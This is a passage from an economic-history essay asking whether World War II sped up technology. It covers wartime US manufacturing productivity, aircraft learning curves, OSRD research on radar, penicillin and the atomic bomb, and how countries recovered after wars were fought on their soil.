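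Field estimates that between those years manufacturing output grew by 1.98 percent a year, hours worked by 1.94 percent and capital by 6.75 percent. With his weights of 0.3 for capital and 0.7 for labour:

TFP growth = 1.98 − 0.3 × 6.75 − 0.7 × 1.94 = −1.40 percent a year

Total factor productivity (TFP) in manufacturing fell by about 9 percent from 1941 to 1948. It had grown by 3.05 percent a year from 1929 to 1941. Had it kept to that pace, as in Field's counterfactual, it would have been about 24 percent higher in 1948 than in 1941.

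The size of the fall in TFP depends heavily on how capital is measured. The government built many factories, and Field adds them to privately owned capital. They increase the total by 8 percent in 1941, 50 percent in 1944 and 32 percent in 1948. A factory designed to make one weapon may have been nearly useless in 1948, in which case counting it in full makes postwar industry look less efficient than it was. Without the government's factories, capital grew by 3.90 percent a year and TFP fell by only 0.55 percent a year, which was Field's estimate in 2018.

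Labour productivity avoids this problem because the calculation leaves capital out. It grew by 3.22 percent a year from 1929 to 1941 and by 0.04 percent a year from 1941 to 1948. Workers had more machinery in 1948 than in 1941, so output per hour should have risen even without new knowledge. The near-zero growth after 1941 is probably the best evidence against a lasting wartime gain in manufacturing.

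*The decline of US manufacturing productivity between 1941 and 1948* (Field 2023) also estimates that TFP fell by 5.1 percent a year from 1941 to 1945, though this figure is less certain than the one for 1941–48. Together, the two figures imply catch-up growth of about 3.5 percent a year from 1945 to 1948.

One reason for the wartime fall was that factories had to retool for new products. *Reflections on Alexander Field's The Economic Consequences of U.S. Mobilization* (Rockoff 2025) compares this with Ford's switch from the Model T to the Model A in 1927, when retooling cut the company's output from about 1.55 million cars to 400,000. In 1942 much of American industry went through a similar changeover at once. Shortages made the fall worse. Japan cut off most natural rubber, German submarines threatened the tankers that carried oil to the north-east, and firms hoarded materials while other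 production lines stood idle for lack of them.

### The choice of years

Gordon's evidence was decade-by-decade estimates of TFP for the whole economy, which show growth almost twice as fast in the 1940s as in the 1930s. Field objects that TFP is always low in a slump, because firms don't fully use their workers and machines. Unemployment was close to 15 percent in 1940, so a calculation that starts in that year counts recovery from the Depression as wartime progress.

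Field instead measures total factor productivity (TFP) growth from 1929 to 1941 and from 1941 to 1948. Unemployment was still 9.9 percent in 1941, so he adjusts for it. From a century of data, he estimates that each percentage-point fall in the unemployment rate adds about 1 percent to TFP, and he raises the 1941 level by about 6 percent. This increases measured growth for 1929–1941 and reduces it for 1941–1948.

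| Estimate of economy-wide TFP growth (% a year) | Depression years | War years |
|---|---|---|
| Gordon, 1930–40 and 1940–50 | 1.8 | 3.4 |
| Field, 1929–41 and 1941–48, unadjusted | 2.80 | 2.63 |
| Field, adjusted for unemployment in 1941 | 3.29 | 1.80 |
| Field, also using Gordon's changes to the capital figures | 2.81 | 1.69 |

Changing the years alone removes Gordon's wartime acceleration. It is less clear that growth slowed, because the unadjusted rates are nearly the same. The evidence for a slowdown depends on how much slack the economy still had in 1941, which economists disagree about. Field counts people on government relief work as unemployed, and Gordon has argued elsewhere that spare capacity had run out by 1941.

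Total factor productivity (TFP) kept rising in the economy as a whole while it fell in manufacturing. Wholesale and retail trade, railways, and electricity and gas supply contributed most to the rise. The war had left these industries short of new equipment, so they had to get more out of what they already had. If building weapons had made American industry more efficient, TFP should have risen first in the factories that built them.

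### How costs can fall without a gain in productivity

Field's example of the two bombers is easier to follow with some invented figures. Suppose the first B-24s each take 100 units of labour and machinery to build, and the last take 40. The factory then retools for the larger B-29. The first B-29s take 250 units each, and practice brings this down to 120. An observer would have seen the labour and machinery needed per plane fall every month except during the changeover.

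The factory becomes more productive only if one B-29 is worth more than three B-24s. If it is worth three, the factory spends 40 units for the equivalent of one B-24, as before. If it is worth two, the factory spends 60, and productivity has fallen by a third.

The same thing happened on a larger scale when factories switched from cars to weapons and back. Car production stopped in February 1942 and resumed in October 1945, and manufacturers did no design work on new models for thirty months of that time. The government banned television set production from April 1942 to August 1945, although commercial television had debuted in 1939. Factories gained practice in making bombers instead of the goods they would return to making after the war.

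### Inside the aircraft plants

The gains on the production line may still have been real. The engineer Theodore Wright had noticed by 1936 that the cost of an aircraft model falls in a regular way as a plant builds more of it, and wartime data seemed to confirm his rule. But the government preferred to order from plants it expected to deliver quickly, so a plant may have built more aircraft because it was already productive, rather than becoming productive by building more.

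In *Learning by Necessity*, Ilzetzki (2024) used changes in military strategy to test whether larger orders raised productivity, since more efficient plants may also have attracted more orders. For example, the loss of 60 of 376 bombers on a raid in August 1943 convinced air force commanders that bombers needed fighter escorts. Such a decision raises orders at fighter plants in general, whether or not any one plant has become more efficient. Ilzetzki therefore predicted each production line's orders from the output of the same broad type of aircraft at all other plants, then checked whether lines with more predicted orders became more productive.

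The data come from monthly reports that manufacturers had to send to the air force. They cover 61 plants and 83 aircraft models. They record the hours of labour that went into the last plane delivered each month and the floor space in use, which serves as the measure of capital. In the 2023 version of the study, Ilzetzki finds that 1 percent more demand raised total factor productivity (TFP) by about a third of a percent within a year. At that rate, 10 percent more orders would make a production line about 3 percent more productive than it would otherwise have been.

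New orders raised TFP about twice as much in plants that had used their machinery most intensively early in the war as in other plants. Ilzetzki calls this "learning by necessity". A plant with idle shifts can meet a new order by adding workers, but a plant near capacity has to find a better way of working. Busy plants sent about 10 percent more of their work to outside workshops in the six months after a rise in demand. They also seem to have been quicker to replace near-handmade construction with assembly lines, which car makers had used for decades. Much of the progress in aircraft production therefore came from a young industry adopting existing methods.

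Longer hours do not explain the improvement, because plants used their machinery most intensively at the end of 1942, and productivity surged as usage then fell. Over the war, the industry's labour and floor space grew about 2.5 times, while monthly aircraft output grew about 3.5 times even though the aircraft were getting heavier.

Ilzetzki compares production lines with one another, so his method does not measure effects that were the same for all of them. His result is therefore compatible with Field's. Orders could make one bomber plant more productive than another while shortages and retooling lowered productivity across manufacturing.

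### Experience or the passage of time

Costs might also have fallen because technology and management were improving generally, regardless of how many units a factory had made. The two explanations are usually hard to tell apart, because experience in a growing industry increases steadily over time. War production was much less steady. Ford's output of one armoured car rose to 400 a month in September 1943 and had collapsed by the following spring, yet the labour needed for each car kept falling.

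Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2022), in *Can Stimulating Demand Drive Costs Down?*, used such swings to separate the two. In simplified form, they estimated:

monthly % change in unit cost = −a − b × (monthly % growth in experience)

Experience is the total number of units made so far, b is the effect of learning, and a is the fall that would occur even if experience stood still. For aircraft, ships and vehicles, a was 2.2 and b was 0.217. Experience grew by an average of 20.1 percent a month, so learning took 4.4 percent off the labour needed per unit each month and time took off another 2.2. The 2020 version of their study gives results for three sets of data:

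| Data | Average fall per month (%) | Fall for each doubling of experience (%) | Share of the fall due to time (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour per unit: 152 series for aircraft, ships and vehicles | 6.6 | 14 | 33 |
| Unit costs of 523 military products | 0.8 | 4 | 60 |
| Army contract prices, seven branches | 0.8 | 7 | 54 |

Omitting time from the equation raises the estimated fall in costs for each doubling of experience only slightly in the first set, from 14 to 16 percent, but it raises the estimated effect of experience by nearly 80 percent in the other two. The second set covers a much wider range of goods than the first, and its costs fell far more slowly. A forecaster who treated aircraft as typical of a war economy would greatly overestimate the general fall in costs.

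The part due to time would not necessarily have happened in peace. At 2.2 percent a month, labour per unit falls by about 23 percent a year, which is too fast for an ordinary peacetime trend. It may include the effects of wartime research and extra machinery, which the equation leaves out. The split is also fragile in places. When Lafond and his co-authors gave each army branch its own time trend, the effect of experience on contract prices disappeared, though the margin of error was wide.

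The aircraft study and the cost study differ over what drives the gains. Lafond and his co-authors find that total experience matters and the current rate of production hardly does. Ilzetzki finds that current production matters, and that the effect of past experience fades quickly once he accounts for current production. He warns that the two effects are difficult to separate in his data, but Lafond and his co-authors think wartime production was uneven enough to separate them. If the gains depend on current orders, they would shrink when the orders stop after a war, even if no knowledge was lost.

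### What lasted after production stopped

Field accepts that aircraft workers got much better at making individual models and moderately better at making aircraft in large numbers. He finds almost no sign that they got better at manufacturing in general.

Experience in building a particular aircraft model was of little use after 1945. Of the 21 American aircraft types with production runs of more than 5,000, 15 were out of production by the end of that year. Factories built 18,482 B-24s but only 742 B-52s, the main American heavy bomber of the following decades. Skill in mass-producing bombers had few uses in an industry that now made small numbers of much more complicated aircraft. Most of the machine tools could perform only one task and ended up as scrap.

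Some of the wartime savings also came from lower quality. Liberty ships took less labour partly because shipyards welded their hulls instead of riveting them. More than 100 sank within ten years because poor welds let the hull or deck crack. Field cites Peter Thompson's finding that extra machinery and lower quality account for much of the apparent learning in the shipyards.

Even lasting productivity gains in these industries would barely have raised productivity across manufacturing. Ships, aircraft and other transport equipment apart from cars made up 2.2 percent of manufacturing output in 1941, 20.7 percent in 1944 and 2.7 percent in 1948. By a rough calculation, if this whole group had kept a 35 percent productivity gain, roughly what Ilzetzki's totals imply for the number of aircraft built, manufacturing productivity in 1948 would have been only about 1 percent higher.

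After the war, the United States still had seven times its 1939 aluminium capacity, a synthetic rubber industry and two long oil pipelines. Ilzetzki also finds that among plants that had been short of capacity, those that built 10 percent more aircraft during the war had about 1.3 percent more growth in patents over the following decade. He has no postwar production data, so he cannot tell whether the plants' productivity gains also lasted.

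### Critics and replies

In 2025 the journal *Social Science History* published a symposium on Field's book about the mobilisation. Most contributors accepted his main finding, but Field notes that Gordon remains unconvinced. Much of the remaining doubt concerns prices. A government index created in the late 1970s and extended back to the war shows falling prices for military goods, which would imply higher output and productivity. But munitions are hard to value, and Field points out that three leading economists of the period, including Simon Kuznets, already disputed the official view. The Federal Reserve's production index does not help, because by 1944 officials were calculating more than half of it from hours worked and an assumed rise in productivity, so using it to measure productivity would be circular.

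These problems mainly affect the figures for 1942–45. The comparison of 1941 with 1948 could also be wrong if goods improved in ways that the price data missed. But to cancel the fall in TFP, the data would have to understate output growth by 1.4 percentage points a year for all seven years. To bring TFP growth up to its prewar rate, the error would have to be about 4.5 points a year, which is very unlikely.

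Peter Meyer, another contributor, raised the issue of workforce quality, since wartime factories hired many inexperienced people. Field does not correct for this. He answers that the change of products had made much of the older workers' experience useless, and that employers valued women's dexterity in electronics and small-parts assembly. The objection is weaker for 1948, when most of the wartime rise in women's employment had disappeared.

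Field also argues that his conclusion holds even if productivity didn't fall during the war, because most of what factories learned applied to products they soon stopped making.

Rockoff accepts the fall in total factor productivity but suggests that success in the war made engineers more confident and managers more willing to fund them. His example is his father, a rubber chemist who averaged 0.8 successful patent applications a year before the war, 0.5 during it and 1.8 from 1946 to 1960. Rockoff found no sign that the later patents drew on specific wartime discoveries, and he thinks the main cause of the increase was probably the growth of his father's company. Field replies that such an effect is hard to assess, and that overconfidence after 1945 may also have helped lead the United States into Vietnam.

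A comparison that ends in 1948 could miss benefits that took longer to appear, including those from wartime research contracts, which paid for new knowledge rather than large numbers of weapons. Field responds that manufacturing TFP grew by only 1.49 percent a year from 1949 to 1973, about half its rate in the 1930s. That is evidence against Gordon's claim that the war raised productivity growth in manufacturing. It is weaker evidence about what would have happened without the war, since growth had already slowed from 5.12 percent a year in the 1920s and might have slowed further in peacetime. Even at the later rate of 1.49 percent a year, manufacturing TFP would have risen about 11 percent from 1941 to 1948, whereas it actually fell about 9 percent.

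## American war research: radar, penicillin and the atomic bomb

American factories spent most of the war mass-producing existing designs. The government also paid for new research through the Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD), which worked on microwave radar, penicillin and the early stages of the atomic bomb. How well these projects support the claim that war speeds up technology depends on what scientists already knew in 1939 and how long the remaining work would have taken in peacetime.

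### How the OSRD worked

Before the war, the US government paid for very little research outside its own laboratories, except in agriculture. In June 1940 the engineer Vannevar Bush proposed a committee of scientists to work on weapons, and President Roosevelt approved it the same month. A year later Roosevelt expanded it into the Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD), which also covered medicine and could develop devices as well as research them. Gross and Sampat (2020), in *America, Jump-started*, count 2,254 OSRD contracts with 461 firms and universities, worth more than $9 billion in today's money. At the height of the war, the government funded the research behind nearly one in eight American patents, over five times the prewar share.

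Civilian scientists chose most of the problems. Gross and Sampat (2022), in *The World War II Crisis Innovation Model*, describe how specialised sections met officers who knew what the forces lacked, then drew up proposals, each with a likely contractor, cost and duration. A committee voted on the proposals every week, and Bush made the final decision. In medicine, researchers sent in their own proposals and panels of specialists graded them, a new practice at the time. Bush's first condition for any project was that it help win the current war. He ranked the atomic bomb above advanced rockets because he thought it had a better chance of being ready in time.

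The contracts also saved time. They stated the goal in general terms and left the method to the researchers. Contractors usually started work under a letter of intent, weeks or months before anyone signed the contract. The OSRD also preferred institutions that needed few new staff or buildings, so ten of them received 60 percent of the money. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), Harvard and Caltech alone received nearly half.

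A working prototype still needed much work before it became a useful weapon. An OSRD office found manufacturers to build enough units for a field test, from a single radar set to thousands of rockets. Soldiers sometimes misused new equipment or drew the wrong conclusions from their own tests, so scientists accompanied the equipment to the battle zones, trained the users and reported faults. Few peacetime research programmes follow an invention from prototype through manufacturing to use in the field.

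### Invention after the war

In *America, Jump-started*, Gross and Sampat test whether this spending had lasting effects. They linked the OSRD's records to all American patents granted from 1920 to 1979 and sorted the patents into clusters, each consisting of one technology in one county. For each cluster, they calculated the share of patents filed between 1941 and 1948 that came from OSRD research. They then estimated, in simplified form:

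log(patents per year) = β × log(OSRD share) + cluster effect + year effect

The cluster effect controls for lasting differences between places, and β is estimated separately for each year. Before 1940, clusters that would later have high and low OSRD shares grew at about the same rate. Patenting in the high-share clusters then jumped during the war, dropped back when it ended and rose steadily from the 1950s. Doubling a cluster's OSRD share was associated with 20 percent more patents by 1960 and 30 percent more by 1970. By then, the most heavily funded clusters were producing 40 to 50 percent more patents a year than clusters with no OSRD funding.

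Middlesex County in Massachusetts, home to MIT and Harvard, is an extreme case. Its communications patents rose nearly thirtyfold during the war and then fell almost to their prewar level. By 1965 they had risen again to more than ten times that level.

Gross and Sampat conclude that the war created local concentrations of skilled people and firms, which then attracted more of both. In support, they find that new firms entered the funded clusters, outside firms moved in, and the largest patent holder's share of each cluster's patents fell. Patents that cite OSRD patents account for almost none of the growth, which suggests that it didn't come mainly from people improving the wartime inventions. Firms that had held OSRD contracts account for little of it. Continued government research money doesn't seem to explain the growth either, because the effect was about as large in clusters that received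 little such money after the war.

This argument works by ruling out other explanations, but it doesn't rule out military purchases of finished electronics, which could also have kept these places growing. The check on government money uses patents from government-funded research, so it would not detect those purchases. The effect also came entirely from counties that were already among the top 5 percent for patenting in the 1930s, so the same money might have had no lasting effect in a place without universities and laboratories.

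The comparison cannot show whether total invention rose, because inventors may have moved between clusters. Suppose two clusters each produce 100 patents a year, and after the war the inventors behind 20 of those patents move from the unfunded cluster to the funded one. The funded cluster now produces 50 percent more patents than the other, 120 compared with 80, but the total is still 200. Gross and Sampat acknowledge this problem, and they find that patenting fell after the war in clusters with little OSRD funding, which is consistent with inventors having moved.

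Their national results show that American patenting changed direction. By 1970, patenting in the quarter of technologies with the most OSRD funding had grown, relative to other technologies, over 50 percent more in the United States than in Britain and France. Most of these technologies were in electronics and communications. This again compares some technologies with others, so the result would be the same if engineers had left other fields for electronics.

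### Radar

Radar was already in use when the war began. In 1904 the German inventor Christian Hülsmeyer had shown that reflected radio waves could detect a ship, but shipping lines would not buy his device. By the early 1930s Britain, Germany, the United States and Japan were all working on radar, according to the Office of the Secretary of Defense's *Technological Innovation During Protracted War* (2015). By September 1939 Britain had a system that detected approaching bombers and directed fighters towards them. Germany had better sets but no comparable system for using them. Invention & Technology's *The Road To Radar* explains that the American navy, army and private firms worked separately because nobody saw a pressing need for a single programme. Fear of war, and in Britain mainly fear of bombers, did much to bring about this first generation of radar.

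The war's main contribution was microwave radar. Shorter waves locate a target more precisely and need a smaller antenna, so a set can fit inside an aircraft. The British magnetron supplied the power that earlier microwave sets had lacked. In November 1940 the OSRD's predecessor opened the Radiation Laboratory at MIT with about 20 scientists, who were testing sets from the roofs by January. The laboratory eventually employed nearly 4,000 people and worked on more than 100 radar systems. By 1945 the American forces had bought over $3 billion worth of radar.

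MIT claimed in its 1946 history of the laboratory that the laboratory had advanced its field by 25 years in five. If so, the radar of 1945 would otherwise have arrived around 1965. That is hard to believe, and MIT had an obvious interest in the claim. RCA and other companies were experimenting with microwave collision warnings in the 1930s, and engineers in the Soviet Union and Japan had independently built similar magnetrons by 1940. Airlines would also have wanted the technology. A delay of five to ten years without the war seems more likely, though this is a guess.

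The war did much less for radar in Japan. By one estimate, Japan had only 5 to 10 percent of the research staff that the Americans considered necessary for a full programme. Its army and navy ran separate projects and built incompatible systems for telling friendly aircraft from enemy ones. By the end of 1944, bombing had destroyed or displaced about 80 percent of Japan's capacity to make microwave equipment. Germany started the war ahead in radar technology and then fell behind, partly because too many agencies worked on it without talking to one another.

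### Penicillin and malaria drugs

The Scottish scientist Alexander Fleming reported in 1929 that a mould stopped bacteria from growing. Ten years later a team at Oxford under Howard Florey and Ernst Chain began to purify the active substance, penicillin, and by 1941 they had tried it on a few patients. They could not make enough for proper trials, and the war at first slowed the work because it left British drug companies in no position to help. Florey therefore took the problem to the United States.

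A US Department of Agriculture laboratory that specialised in growing moulds worked on raising the yield of penicillin. The OSRD's medical committee persuaded several reluctant drug companies to work on producing it, helped them get scarce equipment and arranged for them to share information without breaking competition law. The committee also supplied the drug to hospitals in return for detailed case reports, which eventually covered more than 10,000 patients. Another agency later helped build large plants.

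American penicillin output rose from 40 million units a month in 1942 to nearly 650 billion in June 1945. One patient needed about a million units, so monthly production went from enough for about 40 people to enough for nearly 650,000. The cost of 100,000 units fell from $20 to less than $1.

The committee also paid for an attempt to make penicillin synthetically, which failed. Chemists who had promised results within months did not complete a practical synthesis until 1957. Gross and Sampat report that the attempt may even have delayed fermentation, the method that succeeded, because companies hesitated to build plants that a synthetic drug could make worthless.

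Nobody has established when mass-produced penicillin would have arrived without the war. One reason to expect a long delay is that companies needed persuading to produce it even in wartime, partly because they could not get a strong patent on a known molecule. But the discovery and the first human tests owed little to military funding, and earlier antibacterial drugs had shown that there was a large market, which suggests a shorter delay. Streptomycin, the first effective antibiotic against tuberculosis, was discovered in 1943 in a university search for antibiotics that the drug company Merck had supported since before the United States entered the war. A delay of a few years, perhaps as many as ten, seems more plausible than one of several decades.

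Research on malaria produced less during the war. When Japan seized Java in 1942, the United States lost nearly all its supply of quinine, the standard treatment. American researchers tested more than 14,000 compounds in animals and 80 in people, but soldiers ended up taking atabrine, which a German company had developed before the war. The researchers' main contribution was to show that it was safe and effective. The search also led to chloroquine, which chemists at Bayer had first made in 1934. It came too late for the war but later became a very important treatment.

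The effect on medical science lasted longer. In *The Therapeutic Consequences of the War*, Gross and Sampat find that the medical programme had mixed results during the war but a large influence afterwards. *Long-Term Effects of the US Medical Research Effort During World War II* (2025), a summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research, says the programme cost around $400 million in 2024 dollars, or 5 percent of the OSRD's budget. In funded subjects that had seen little research before the war, publications had roughly doubled by the early 1950s and stayed high for decades. In established subjects, they rose during the war but were back near their 1940 level by 1970. Wartime money seems to have had its most lasting effect in new fields. As with the patent clusters, though, some of the gain may have come from researchers leaving other subjects.

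### The decision to build an atomic bomb

In December 1938 the German chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann split uranium nuclei, a process called fission, by bombarding them with neutrons. Scientists around the world published more than 100 papers on fission within a year. Each split nucleus releases energy and more neutrons, which can split further nuclei in a chain reaction. A bomb needs an extremely fast chain reaction. Uranium-235 can produce one, but it makes up only 0.7 percent of natural uranium and is very hard to separate from the rest. The alternative is plutonium, which has to be made from uranium in a nuclear reactor.

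American funding for atomic research was tiny at first. The navy's research laboratory provided $1,500 in 1939. The army added $6,000 after Albert Einstein and the refugee physicist Leo Szilard warned Roosevelt that Germany might build an atomic bomb. The committee that Roosevelt set up was at least as interested in powering submarines as in weapons, and it accomplished little.

In early 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, refugee physicists in Birmingham, calculated that a bomb would need far less uranium-235 than other scientists had assumed. They had time for the problem because officials considered them a security risk and kept them out of radar research. Their estimate of about a kilogram was much too low, but they were right that a bomb was feasible. In July 1941 Britain's MAUD Committee agreed and described how to build one.

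The British sent the committee's reports to Washington, where the head of the American uranium committee locked them in his safe without showing them to his colleagues. Mark Oliphant, a physicist visiting from Britain, discovered this in August 1941 and pressed the case for a bomb with Bush and other leading scientists. On 9 October Bush told Roosevelt that a bomb might be possible before the war ended, and Roosevelt told him to proceed.

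Nobody knew which way of making the material would work on a large scale, so the OSRD pursued five at once, three for separating uranium-235 and two for making plutonium. In December 1942 a team in Chicago achieved the first controlled chain reaction. Their reactor would have taken 70,000 years to make enough plutonium for a bomb. That same month, Roosevelt approved $400 million for full-scale plants. By then the army had set up the Manhattan Project under General Leslie Groves, and in May 1943 the project took over the OSRD's fission research.

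The OSRD had spent about $19 million on fission. The whole bomb project cost about $2 billion, nearly four times what the OSRD spent on everything, and employed around 125,000 people at its peak. More than four-fifths of the money went to the factories at Oak Ridge in Tennessee and Hanford in Washington State, which made the uranium-235 and plutonium. Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bombs, received about 4 percent. The first test took place on 16 July 1945, less than four years after Roosevelt's decision and six and a half years after the discovery of fission.

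### Why Germany and Japan did not build one

Germany was the first country with an office devoted to military uses of nuclear energy. It controlled thousands of tons of uranium ore, and its invasion of Norway gave it control of the world's largest producer of heavy water, which some reactors need. In the winter of 1941–42, German and American spending and results were still similar, according to the Office of the Secretary of Defense study.

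The two programmes soon diverged, and Germany never achieved a chain reaction. Several German methods of separating uranium failed in 1942, and an experimental reactor in Leipzig exploded. Hitler dismissed the work as "Jewish physics". But the study gives most weight to the war itself. As it became clear that the fighting would last, German army officials concluded that a bomb would not be ready in time and that their scientists should do more immediately useful work.

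In Japan, the army and navy ran separate atomic bomb projects that never employed more than 20 to 30 researchers and technicians at a time, with some help from civilian laboratories. Japanese scientists calculated that a serious effort would take a tenth of the country's electricity and half its copper. Many thought that even the United States could not build a bomb during the war. They kept working partly because the projects protected young physicists from conscription.

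Even Britain, which had done the crucial early calculations, could not afford to continue alone and sent its scientists to join the American project. The United States could put $2 billion into an uncertain weapon because it was rich and its factories were out of range of enemy bombers. The war sped up the American project but gave Germany a reason to shrink its own.

### When a bomb would have come in peacetime

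Historians do not agree on when a bomb would have been built without the war. Some participants in the Manhattan Project thought that the United States could never have built one in peacetime, because Congress would not have paid for it. Margaret Gowing, the official historian of the British project, judged that the war might have ended before anyone used an atomic bomb if the MAUD committee had not made its case so clearly and urgently. The first test came only three weeks before the United States bombed Hiroshima, and Japan surrendered nine days after the bombing.

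The atomic bomb might eventually have been built without the war. Physicists everywhere knew about fission, and governments and companies wanted reactors for submarines and electricity. Reactors also produce plutonium, so a country with a nuclear power programme would have been much of the way to a bomb. Much of the Manhattan Project's cost came from pursuing several methods at once to save time, and a slower programme could have tested them one by one. Congress's attitude to spending in the 1930s is also a poor guide to what it would have done if a hostile power had seemed close to building a bomb.

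Britain's later project gives a rough idea of how long it takes to build a bomb. The British government decided to build one in January 1947 and tested it in October 1952, nearly six years later. Its scientists already knew that a bomb would work, and several had helped to build the American ones. Without the war, physicists might have built a first reactor in the mid-1940s, and a government might have decided on a weapon a few years later. Six to eight more years would put the first test in the mid-1950s. Tense rivalry between countries could have moved the date closer to 1950, while more relaxed relations could have delayed it until well into the 1960s.

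If the bomb would have arrived in 1955 without the war, the war cut the time from the discovery of fission to the bomb from about sixteen and a half years to six and a half, a pace about two and a half times as fast. But this figure comes from the project that received more money and higher priority than any other, in the country best able to afford it. Forecasters should therefore treat it as close to an upper limit for the effect of that war, not as an average for technology.

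### What the research effort cost

Total patent applications in the United States had fallen by nearly 50 percent by 1943, as firms moved people and money into war production. The government's large share of patents at the height of the war was therefore part of a much smaller total. Some inventors may have kept working without filing patents, but the fall makes it unlikely that war research raised the overall rate of invention during the war.

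The OSRD also took scientists away from other work. By October 1941, two months before the United States entered the war, its research involved 78 percent of the country's leading physicists and 52 percent of its leading chemists. Conscription reduced the supply of new scientists. In *Science, the Endless Frontier*, his 1945 report to the president, Bush estimated that the war had kept about 150,000 students from earning degrees in science and technology. The British railway engineer Sir William Stanier, a wartime government adviser, wrote in 1956 that progress outside the favoured fields had almost stopped, and that the effect lasted long after the fighting. His views, which come from Edgerton's account published by Imperial College London, are those of an experienced witness without measurements.

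The effects of the patent office's secrecy orders are easier to measure. Inventors could not appeal, and those who disobeyed risked two years in prison. In *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, Gross (2022) reports that the office had issued 11,182 orders by June 1945, covering about one in 25 applications. It lifted nearly all of them that November.

Firms that had received many secrecy orders were more likely to stop patenting in the affected technologies, and the effect lasted until at least 1960. It was strongest among small firms and those without an OSRD contract. These firms could not easily sell what they had invented, and they had no government research money to compensate. Gross searched Du Pont's product catalogues for chemical terms that had first appeared in patent titles during the war. Almost none of the terms from secret patents appeared in the 1944 and 1946 editions,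 although terms from other patents did.

To see whether secrecy also held back other inventors, Gross compared secret patents filed early in the war with those filed near its end, which stayed secret for a much shorter time. He measured each against other patents from the same field and year. Among firms without OSRD contracts, secret patents from 1945 were nearly 15 percent more likely to receive a later citation than those from 1940. The difference came mainly from citations in patents filed three or four years after the original, and then faded. Secrecy therefore seems to have reduced follow-up inventions for a few years, but not permanently.

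Governments also spent heavily on weapons that achieved little. The physiologist and member of Parliament A. V. Hill thought Britain's worst waste was its anti-aircraft rocket programme, which Winston Churchill strongly supported. Churchill also ordered giant machines for digging trenches towards the German lines, but the fall of France made the machines useless. Edgerton points out that they might have been decisive in a different war. Governments have to place orders before they know how a war will develop, so some waste is unavoidable.

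The German V-2, the first long-range ballistic missile, is harder to justify. The historian Michael Neufeld estimates that the programme cost about a quarter as much as the Manhattan Project, a comparable burden for Germany's smaller economy. Germany fired about 3,000 of the missiles, each with a warhead of about one tonne. Together they carried less explosive than British bombers dropped on Dortmund in a single day in March 1945. The missiles killed about 5,000 people, and at least 10,000 prisoners died producing them. The V-2 did almost nothing to help Germany, though it advanced rocketry and both superpowers used its technology after the war.

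### Which technologies the war hurried

These cases mostly fit Quiggin's argument that the war put earlier research to use. Conant, who ran the OSRD's weapons research, said that in an emergency "the basic knowledge at hand had to be turned to good account". The war did produce some new science. For example, chemists at Berkeley first identified plutonium in early 1941, and they and others had to work out its properties before anyone could use it in a bomb. But this research filled gaps in an existing plan. A war in 1920 could not have produced an atomic bomb, however much a government spent, because nobody had discovered the neutron or fission.

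How fast technology advances during a war therefore depends on how much unused knowledge is available when the war starts. The late 1930s were unusually favourable because fission, penicillin and radar were all at a stage where money and engineers could make a large difference.

Governments at war choose which of these opportunities to pursue first according to military need, which can favour the most destructive. The Hiroshima bomb released as much energy as about 15,000 tonnes of TNT. The largest conventional bomb of the war was more than twice as heavy but released only as much energy as six or seven tonnes of TNT. AI Impacts, a research group that studies past technological trends, estimates that the first nuclear weapons raised explosive energy per unit of weight as much as 7,000 years of progress at the earlier rate would have. It found no clear jump in explosive power per dollar.

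The size of the jump in explosive power comes from the physics of fission, so a bomb built in 1955 would have been just as large a departure from the earlier trend. Because of the war, governments developed the bomb sooner and in secret, and used it before they had agreed on how to control it. Slower development might have left time for an agreement, but it might also have led several rivals to build bombs at about the same time, without having seen what the weapons did to a city.

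## Countries where the fighting took place, and how they recovered

No foreign army fought on the American mainland in either world war, so the American record provides no evidence of how war affects technology in a country where it is fought. Federle and colleagues provide the broadest evidence on such countries.

The standard list of wars names the countries that took part but not where they fought, so Federle and colleagues located 1,737 battles and assigned each to a country by present-day borders. The war of 1911 between Italy and the Ottoman Empire, for example, counts as a war in Libya, with Italy and Turkey as belligerents fighting outside their own borders. They left out naval battles and remote islands, so the United States is never a war site in their data, despite Pearl Harbor and the fighting in Alaska's Aleutian Islands.

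They measured the intensity of a war by its casualties as a share of the war site's prewar population. Their main results describe a war in which this share is 2 percent, which is about average:

| Change relative to prewar trend | War site | Belligerent fighting elsewhere | Country outside the war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | Almost 10% lower after 4 years, 5% lower after 8 | No clear change | Small fall |
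| Capital stock | Over 4% lower within 8 years | Small fall | Small fall |
| TFP | Immediate, sharp fall | Slight rise, not statistically significant | No change |
| Military spending | Up by 2.5% of prewar output at its peak | Up by about the same | No change |

Output in a country where a war is fought takes about 12 years to return to its prewar trend, although the average war lasts only three. Military spending rises equally in countries that fight on their own soil and those that fight only elsewhere, so it cannot explain why only the first group loses output. Output falls even in countries that win a war on their own soil.

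Only 40 of the war-site cases have data on TFP, compared with 206 for output, so the productivity results are based on less evidence. The slight rise among belligerents fighting elsewhere could be due to chance.

Institutions also deteriorate in war sites. Courts become less independent, elections less fair and the media less free. Of the three, only media freedom also declines in belligerents fighting elsewhere, and it declines less. Weaker courts could slow technology development long after the fighting stops, because investors need to trust that they will keep their returns. Federle and colleagues do not test this effect.

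Growth often slows before a civil war begins, so a weak economy may help cause the war. The study found no such pattern before wars between states. Its results for those wars were also nearly the same after excluding six that governments had started partly because of short-term economic trouble, such as Argentina's invasion of the Falkland Islands in 1982. The estimate could still understate the true loss if aggressors attack countries whose economies they expect to grow strongly. Countries that start wars are also much less likely to become war sites, so belligerents that had fighting on their own soil may also differ from the others in other ways.

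### The Phoenix factor

In *The Costs of Major Wars*, Organski and Kugler (1977) studied how long the losers of major wars stay weak. They tracked winners, losers and neutral countries in 32 cases, using national output to measure power. The wars had little lasting effect on winners and neutrals. Losers fell behind at first, but the effect of defeat disappeared within 15 to 20 years. Organski and Kugler called this recovery the Phoenix factor.

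The losers only returned to their earlier growth path, so the finding does not show that destruction is good for growth, as is sometimes thought. Some countries do not recover even that well. *Demographic and Economic Consequences of Conflict* (2013) examined the most severe international and civil wars after 1920 and found that all belligerents made up their population losses. Economic recovery was less uniform, and it was the most developed countries that rebounded from immense destruction.

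The economist Mancur Olson argued that defeat might bring a permanent gain because it can remove the cartels and lobby groups that accumulate in stable countries and protect their members from competition. *Exploring the “Phoenix Factor” with the Collective Goods Perspective* tested this on developed countries. Greater economic destruction did lead to faster recovery, as one would expect when there is more to rebuild, but the destruction of political structures did not help explain how fast countries recovered.

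### Why fast recovery is not fast invention

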